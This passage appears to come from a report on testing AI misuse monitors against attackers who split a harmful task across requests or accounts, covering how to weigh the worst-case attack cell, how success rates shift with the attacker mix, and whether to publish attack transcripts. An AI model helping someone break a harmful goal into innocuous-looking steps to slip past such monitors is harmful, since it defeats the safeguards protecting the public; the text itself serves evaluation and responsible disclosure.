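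The worst cell exaggerates the ordinary risk, because few attackers will find it, so a report needs the other cells too. In the specimen, if 90% of attackers ask for the whole task from one account and 10% use the worst cell, 7% of attacks succeed. But the mix can change quickly once a method spreads. If half of the attackers use the worst cell, 31% succeed, even though the monitor hasn't changed. An average describes only the present mix of attackers, which the tester may not know. For a task that could kill many people, the worst cell should count for more, because it shows what a determined attacker can do.

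People may also learn how to attack AI systems from published tests. Kothamasu and colleagues acknowledge that their test could help someone disguise a harmful goal, and they plan to give access only to approved users. Pramod and colleagues chose to release all their transcripts, reasoning that the harmful goals were already public and that the transcripts add little detail. The danger is greater when a set of steps currently works against a real product, and a tester should show it to the provider before publishing it.

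The public mainly needs to know the test's design, the number of trials, and the scores with their uncertainty. Testers can report all of these without publishing the requests. Keeping some tasks private also prevents developers from training a model on the test. But outsiders then can't check whether the supposedly harmless steps are harmless, or whether the matched requests resemble what honest people ask. Giving vetted researchers access would let someone other than the tester check both.
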